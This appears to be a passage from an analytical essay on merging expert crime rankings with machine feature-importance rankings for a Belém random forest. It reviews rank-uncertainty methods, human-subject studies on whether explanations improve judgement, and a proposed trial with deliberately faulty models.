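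### Ties and ranges instead of exact places

Exact ranks suggest more certainty than the evidence supports. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) makes this point about published rankings of hospitals and universities, where a small change in a few measurements can move an institution several places. A simple test for the Belém ranking is to leave out each of the twelve lists in turn and see how far each feature moves.

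| Feature | Place with all lists | Range of places with one list left out |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 1 | 1–2 |
| Robbery | 2 | 1–2 |
| Homicide | 3 | 3–4 |
| Bodily injury | 4 | 3–4 |
| Attempted murder | 5 | 5–6 |
| Drug trafficking | 6 | 5–6 |
| Rape | 7 | 7–11 |
| Month | 8 | 7–13 |
| Fight | 9 | 8–13 |
| Missing person | 10 | 8–15 |
| Traffic damage | 11 | 8–17 |

*(Calculated here, with a cut-off of ten.)*

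The first six features form three pairs. The order within each pair depends on which lists are included, but leaving out any one list does not move a feature from one pair to another. Below sixth place, the order means little. Traffic damage, for example, would be 17th without CIU and eighth without expert 6. Publishing the three pairs and an unordered group of the remaining features would be more accurate than publishing a list from 1 to 25.

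These ranges show only how much the result depends on one contributor. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) uses repeated measurements of importance to estimate a range for each feature's true rank. It constructs the ranges so that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, they all contain the true ranks at once. This joint guarantee matters because readers pick out the top features after seeing the ranking, and a separate guarantee for each feature does not account for that selection. According to the paper, the ranges can be fairly wide as a result.

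*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) explains why such methods often fail to separate features. They have to correct for every pair they compare, and 35 features make 595 pairs. Under the simplest correction, a difference would need a p-value below about 0.00008 instead of 0.05 (calculated here), so many real differences would not pass. The ranges also need repeated measurements, but each Belém expert answered only once.

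Grouping features into tiers requires less certainty than ranking each one. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) considers how far a tree's outputs might be off and checks whether each feature stays ahead of the next throughout that range. If some neighbouring features could swap places, the analyst can still report a group that stays ahead of the rest. The paper says this is often enough to identify the top features, but leaves a detailed study of such rankings to later work.

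Ties may be unavoidable when features are closely correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of such features can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete (ordering every pair) all at once. If one trained model relies on threats and the next on assaults, a ranking that changes with the model is unstable, and a ranking that keeps the same order is wrong about one of the models. The remaining option is to leave the two features tied, which makes the ranking incomplete.

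The three independent researchers checked their proofs with a computer program. The check shows that the results follow from the assumptions, but it doesn't show that the assumptions hold in a given city. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public data sets they surveyed. They propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models and treating two features as tied unless the average difference is large compared with its variation between models. They expect the problem to be milder in random forests, where more trees even out the credit, than in models that build each tree on the previous ones. That is reassuring for Belém, although they call their argument for forests informal.

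ConeXi requires each incoming list to be in strict order, so even if a method gives threats and assaults equal importance, one of them must get an extra point. The merged scores can still tie, but not because a method rated two features equally.

### Weights and their justification

An analyst might try to limit these losses by giving better lists more weight, as *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* does. The paper aims only to keep the merged explanation from being the worst for simplicity, stability or faithfulness.

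The results are mixed. The table shows each explanation's average rank on one credit dataset, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. The researchers calculated the weights with EDAS, a procedure that compares each explanation with the average.

| Explanation | Simplicity | Stability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Anchor | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| LIME | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| SHAP | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

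Here the merged explanation was the simplest but the least faithful, so it fell short on the measure that matters most for an audit. It did better on other data, and with only ten predictions per data set, the difference in faithfulness is not statistically significant. SHAP was the most stable method in every comparison, which suggests that merging it with less stable methods lost some stability. The researchers gave the three measures equal weight because they saw no agreed basis for weighting them differently, so anyone who uses the procedure still has to choose between measures of quality, even though they no longer choose between explanations.

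Weights of this kind are harder to justify for experts. If the analyst weighted each expert's list by how faithfully it describes the forest, a detective who is right about homicide but wrong about the forest would receive a low weight, even though the analyst consulted her for her knowledge of homicide. An analyst who instead weights experts by years of service or past forecasts should record the reason before seeing any list, and print the points from each source next to the total.

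### Averaging models instead of explanations

An analyst who wants to learn which factors matter in the world can combine models instead of merging their explanations. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to use several trained models. The analyst can compute feature importance for each model and average the scores, or average the models' predictions and explain the combined model. The two procedures give different results because importance depends on prediction error, and the error of the combined model is generally not the average of the individual models' errors.

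Suppose the true number of robberies next month is 10, and two models predict 8 and 12. Each has a squared error of 4, and so the average error is 4. The average prediction is 10, with no error at all. In general, for measures of error that are convex, such as squared error,

$$\mathcal{E}\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} f_b\Bigr)\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathcal{E}(f_b)$$

where 𝓔 is a model's error beyond that of the best possible model. Averaging importance scores smooths out random variation but leaves the models' average excess error on the right-hand side untouched. Paillard and colleagues show that for flexible models this error is usually the larger part of the problem. They find that explaining the combined model gives more accurate importance scores, both on standard test data and in a large study of blood proteins from the UK Biobank.

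This approach cannot use an expert's ranking, because a list of ten crimes contains no predictions to average with a model's. To contribute, the detective would have to estimate the chance of a homicide in particular neighbourhoods and months.

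## Whether people judge models better with expert input

Ribeiro Filho and colleagues expect people to accept an explanation more readily when it merges expert expectations with the machine's explanation. Researchers who prefer to compare the two expect people to notice faults they would otherwise miss. Opponents of mixing them fear that people will accept wrong predictions because the explanations look right. Only experiments with people can test these claims, and those experiments need to measure more than acceptance, since someone can be happy with an explanation without understanding the model, finding its faults or making better decisions.

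### Machine explanations alone

An early study tested whether SHAP explanations help people judge alerts, which are cases that a model flags for a person to check, such as possible fraud. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) gave 102 students ten people whom a random forest had flagged as earning over $50,000 a year. The students saw five features of each person and the model's confidence, and decided whether the alert was right. They then judged the same cases with a SHAP explanation added. Accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it, which was not a significant difference. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is too small to matter, put the difference below five percentage points, so the null result does not simply reflect too little data.

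In a second experiment, 57 participants, mostly graduate students in computing or data science, checked predictions about pupils' mathematics results. Each participant saw SHAP explanations for some pupils and not for others, and again the explanations did not significantly affect accuracy. But they changed what people thought about. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 participants who saw the SHAP explanation mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not see it.

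Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, ran a much larger study, in which 1,200 crowd workers identified three similar species of wild bee. Each worker labelled ten photographs alone, then ten with a model's help, then ten more alone. The six groups of 200 differed only in the kind of help they received. Accuracy rose with the model's help in every group, but adding explanations to the model's prediction made no noticeable difference. Participants were no better in the last round than in the first, so they had not learned to recognise the bees from the explanations.

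| Help shown | Wrong predictions that participants repeated |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | 47% |
| Prediction and confidence | 52% |
| Also relevant visual concepts (two methods) | 45%, 48% |
| Also similar training photographs (two methods) | 63%, 69% |

Only explanations by example caused the harm, not those that marked visual concepts, such as a fuzzy orange thorax, as relevant or irrelevant. People evidently take a row of similar bees with the same label as good evidence, even when the label is wrong for the bee in question.

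Both studies used local explanations, whereas the Belém rankings are global. Weerts and colleagues cite a more comparable experiment from 2018, in which showing people a model's internals made them worse at detecting its mistakes on unusual cases. That result may not apply to rankings, which reveal less than a model's full internals, but it is a reason not to assume that global explanations help.

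### Trials and reviews from 2025 and 2026

A more recent study found similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, although they had become more confident. They had been told that the AI's past accuracy was about 76%, and they would probably have done better by always following it. The test statistics imply a sample of only about 27 (calculated here).

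Explanations written by large language models have not clearly helped people judge models better. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people followed an AI more often when it explained its predictions, but much of the increase occurred when the predictions were wrong, and people's accuracy did not meaningfully change. The comparison between right and wrong predictions was exploratory, so it needs to be replicated.

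Confidence scores are a stricter baseline for testing explanations than no help. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes experiments in which explanations of single predictions did not significantly improve decisions beyond showing the model's confidence. It also cites a survey of user studies that found inconsistent results for trust, understanding and performance.

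*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) lists several trials in which explanations improved accuracy or helped people rely on an AI appropriately. One trial was about predicting reoffending, which is closer to the Belém case than bees are. In that trial, showing each feature's contribution helped people with some knowledge of the subject understand the model and calibrate their trust. But the paper describes the evidence on feature-based explanations as insufficient, particularly for tabular data, which the Belém forest uses.

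*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a reason for the mixed results. It reanalyses two earlier experiments to check whether the explanations contained information about the right answer that people were not already using. When people judged whether a text was deceptive, all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. When they judged whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations contained little information that people were not already using, and accuracy barely changed. The paper suggests first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information they miss.

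On this reasoning, the value of expert input depends on the reader. A new analyst in Belém could learn from a merged ranking that officers consider rape a warning sign. An officer who already believes this learns nothing from the entry, which takes a place that could have gone to traffic damage.

The evidence so far does not show that machine explanations generally improve decisions more than the prediction alone does. Explanations may still help in particular tasks, and expert input could make them more useful.

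### Letting people shape the explanation

*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether human input makes an explanation more useful. Participants decided whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a model that was 85% accurate on test data. The explanation method LIME highlighted the ten words that mattered most to each prediction. A second, simpler model learned from people's input which words they would consider relevant, and the display greyed out the others.

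In the first experiment, 118 participants either saw the original highlights or gave input on ten sample reviews. Those who gave input either wrote down the words they thought important or agreed and disagreed with the words LIME had picked. Everyone then judged the same 20 reviews, on half of which the model was wrong. Giving input did not significantly change people's accuracy, but it made them rate the AI as more useful, say they understood it better, and find the task more demanding.

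The quality of the input depended on how Lai and colleagues asked for it. People who wrote down words supplied 11 different ones on average, nearly all of them positive, and the second model then greyed out useful words such as "best". People who responded to LIME's choices approved 52 words, including "annoying" and "waste". This is a reason to show experts the machine's list, but expectations collected this way are no longer independent of the machine.

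A second experiment, with 161 new participants, used the majority opinion of the people who had responded to LIME's choices. Where each participant saw a random set of reviews, again with half the predictions wrong, the results were much better. Accuracy in such a set is

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[a_{\text{right}} + (1 - a_{\text{wrong}})\bigr]$$

where *a* is the share of right or wrong predictions that people accept. The published figures therefore also give the share of right predictions accepted.

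| Random reviews | Original highlights | Panel's input used |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Right predictions accepted (calculated here) | 93.6% | 95.1% |

People rejected more of the model's mistakes without rejecting more of its correct predictions, which is what a good explanation should achieve. However, two other groups in the same experiment judged the fixed set of 20 reviews from the first experiment, and the panel's input did not improve their accuracy, which fell slightly but not significantly. Lai and colleagues think the fixed set was unrepresentative, because participants' errors in the first experiment had clustered in two of its reviews. The favourable result therefore depends on about 80 people and one way of sampling reviews.

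The panel's input did not make the AI seem more useful or speed up the work. Lai and colleagues conclude that these benefits in the first experiment came from people giving input themselves, which let them practise the task and gave them some control. Similarly, the six experts in Belém might like a merged ranking because they had helped to make it, while officers who had not taken part might see no improvement. Both kinds of input made people feel they understood the model better, but Lai and colleagues did not test whether they did. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) notes that people may overestimate their understanding, and recommends comparing what they report with an objective measure.

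The improvement in accuracy could be credited to either merging or comparison. Human input changed the explanation, as in a merged ranking, but the greyed words stayed visible, so readers could still see which words the model had used and people had rejected. Lai and colleagues suggest that this contrast may have revealed the model's errors. The greying may also have removed distractions, or the remaining highlights may have pointed to the right answer. In reviews that the model predicted wrongly, the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer rose from 36% to 44%. Testing a group that saw only the panel's words could have shown whether the machine's explanation contributed anything.

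Human input is also easy to get right for film reviews, since any fluent reader knows that the word "this" doesn't indicate a film's quality. It is much less obvious whether rape reports help to predict homicides, and an expert panel that was wrong about that would grey out the wrong features.

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, replaced machine explanations with human ones. They asked 40 people to answer questions about short texts and explain their answers, some by highlighting the relevant words. Another 136 people then judged whether answers, half of which were wrong, were correct. They saw the answers with human explanations, machine explanations or none, and the researchers told all of them that the answers and explanations came from an AI.

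| Highlighting shown | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Machine (integrated gradients) | 81% |
| None | 79% |
| Machine (conservative LRP) | 73% |
| Human | 72% |

Participants rated the human highlights as more helpful than either machine version, and the difference from integrated gradients was 1.2 points out of five. Their accuracy did not improve, and the differences in the table are not statistically significant. With 15 or 16 people for each kind of highlighting, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

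Across all conditions, participants accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.38. That is partly a result of the design, because being suspicious helps when half the answers are wrong. Even so, helpfulness ratings would have been a poor guide to which explanation to use.

### Explanations that match what people believe

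An officer who expects threats to matter may check a prediction less carefully when its explanation lists threats first. People interviewed for *EUCA* (2021) said they trusted an AI more, and were less inclined to look at its explanation, when its prediction matched their expectations. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) cites research suggesting that data scientists also accept an explanation more readily when it fits their initial beliefs.

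*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) describes how this could bias a decision. Suppose a manager believes that a PhD makes people good at a job. A model's explanation attributes one candidate's predicted performance to a PhD and another's to an online certificate. The manager feels more confident about the candidate with the PhD and hires them, although her added confidence comes from her own belief, not the model. The paper also reports a field experiment in which feature-based explanations led to confirmation bias and affected decision-makers' confidence unevenly.

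Papers often mention confirmation bias, but other experimental evidence for it is limited. *HIVE* (2021) uses the term to describe people's tendency to believe predictions that came with explanations, even when the predictions were wrong. But the study removed the category names so that prior knowledge would play no part. Its result therefore shows that people trust explained predictions too much, not that they favour explanations they already agree with. A survey, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), similarly reports that even empty or random explanations can increase trust.

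Weerts and colleagues came closer to testing whether it matters that an explanation matches people's prior beliefs. Before their second experiment, 20 students marked how each feature value should affect a prediction, and the researchers measured how well SHAP agreed with them. Agreement did not significantly change SHAP's effect on accuracy, but the estimate was so imprecise that a large effect in either direction remains possible. Written comments from the first experiment show that people used their expectations to judge predictions. They took an intuitive explanation as a sign that the prediction was right, and mentally adjusted the model's confidence when the explanation seemed odd.

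Pafla and colleagues suspect a similar bias in their own study. Participants preferred human highlights to those from integrated gradients when the answer was right, perhaps because they would have marked the same words. The researchers admit that they judged the highlights this way themselves before the study began.

### Giving a judgement first

A common proposal is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This is one of several cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick decisions and make people weigh the evidence themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats them as an alternative to explaining the system as a way to reduce over-reliance. Pafla and colleagues recommend them, citing a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which such steps reduced over-reliance. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of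 diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection also reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

Having people answer before they see an explanation does not guarantee a better final answer. The students in the alert experiment judged every case before they saw SHAP explanations, and the participants in the 2026 staged study answered before they saw anything from the AI. The explanation did not improve accuracy in either study. These results do not show how answering first affected accuracy, because that would require a comparison group that did not answer first.

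The studies of first answers concern single cases, so they only indirectly support recording expectations about a model. In a single case, an officer might predict whether neighbourhood D will have a homicide before seeing the model's prediction. To record an expectation about the model, the officer would list the crimes that should matter before seeing how the model ranks them. Either way, the officer has something to compare with the model's output.

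### A trial that would decide between the positions

No published trial appears to have tested a merged ranking of experts and explanation methods on readers, though a little-known one may exist. The experiment by Lai and colleagues is the nearest, but it concerned single predictions and kept the machine's choices visible. A suitable trial would randomly assign officers to four groups:

- Officers in one group see the machine ranking only.
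- Another group sees a single merged ranking.
- A third sees the machine and expert rankings side by side.
- The last group sees the same two rankings side by side, but each officer first writes down what she expects to matter.

The expert rankings should come from people outside the trial, so that no participant prefers a list because they helped make it. All participants should see the same predictions and confidence scores. Including a group that sees no ranking would show whether any of the rankings helps.

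The models need faults that the researchers know about. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and Bohlen, 2026) shows that it is feasible to build a model with systematic errors that users can find and correct. In a preliminary test, 42 participants significantly outperformed the model. All of them had some form of help with the explanations, so the test does not show that they needed that help.

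For crime data, the researchers could plant the faults by altering the records before training. The trial should include shortcuts that no expert would expect, faults in familiar features, and models without a fault. If every model had an unexpected shortcut, the trial would favour comparison with expert expectations, because anyone could find the fault by picking the strangest feature.

| Model | How the researchers make it | Right response |
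|---|---|---|
| Strange shortcut | Add noise complaints before homicides, in the training data only | Report a fault |
| Familiar shortcut | Add threats that clerks supposedly entered after a killing and backdated | Report a fault |
| Surprising but sound | Simulate a city where traffic damage really does precede homicides | Report no fault |
| Expected and sound | Leave the records unchanged, after checking them | Report no fault |

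Before the trial, the researchers would have to confirm that each model uses the planted feature, for example by restoring the original counts and checking that its predictions change.

The main outcome would be how many faults officers find, compared with how often they report a fault in a sound model. Officers would also predict what the model will do in new cases. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) points out that predicting a model's behaviour is easier when it matches what people expect, so someone who ignored the explanation could still score well. The cases should therefore include neighbourhoods with few threats and many noise complaints, where the faulty model's predictions go against common sense.

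The researchers would measure misplaced trust by recording how often officers accept wrong predictions and how often they accept right ones. The models should be wrong about as often as they are in practice, which is about a quarter of the time for the Belém forest. The order of cases also needs to vary between officers, because the 2024 survey cites evidence that people who see a system's strengths early later make more errors with it.

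A study would need about 97 officers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share who find a fault, or about 150 per group after correcting for the six comparisons between four groups (calculated here). Few police forces could spare that many. Each officer could instead judge several models under different displays, but the group that writes down expectations first would still need its own officers, because someone who has done so once may keep doing it in her head.

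Supporters of merging would have a strong argument if officers with the merged ranking found the strange shortcut as often as officers with the lists side by side. This could happen, because even a factor that no expert listed can rank fairly high after merging. In Belém, noise pollution would have scored 60 points and come fourth (calculated here) if all six methods had ranked it first and no expert had listed it, and an attentive officer might question it at that rank. If the merged ranking instead led officers to miss the shortcut and accept more wrong predictions, that would confirm the fear that plausible explanations mislead people.

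Officers who see the lists side by side might report noise complaints and traffic damage equally often, which would mean the comparison had taught them to distrust whatever the experts left out. If officers with only the machine ranking did as well as everyone else on every outcome, there would be little reason to collect expert rankings for readers' benefit. All four groups may miss the familiar shortcut, since experts and methods would both rank threats near the top. Someone would then have to find the fault by examining the records.
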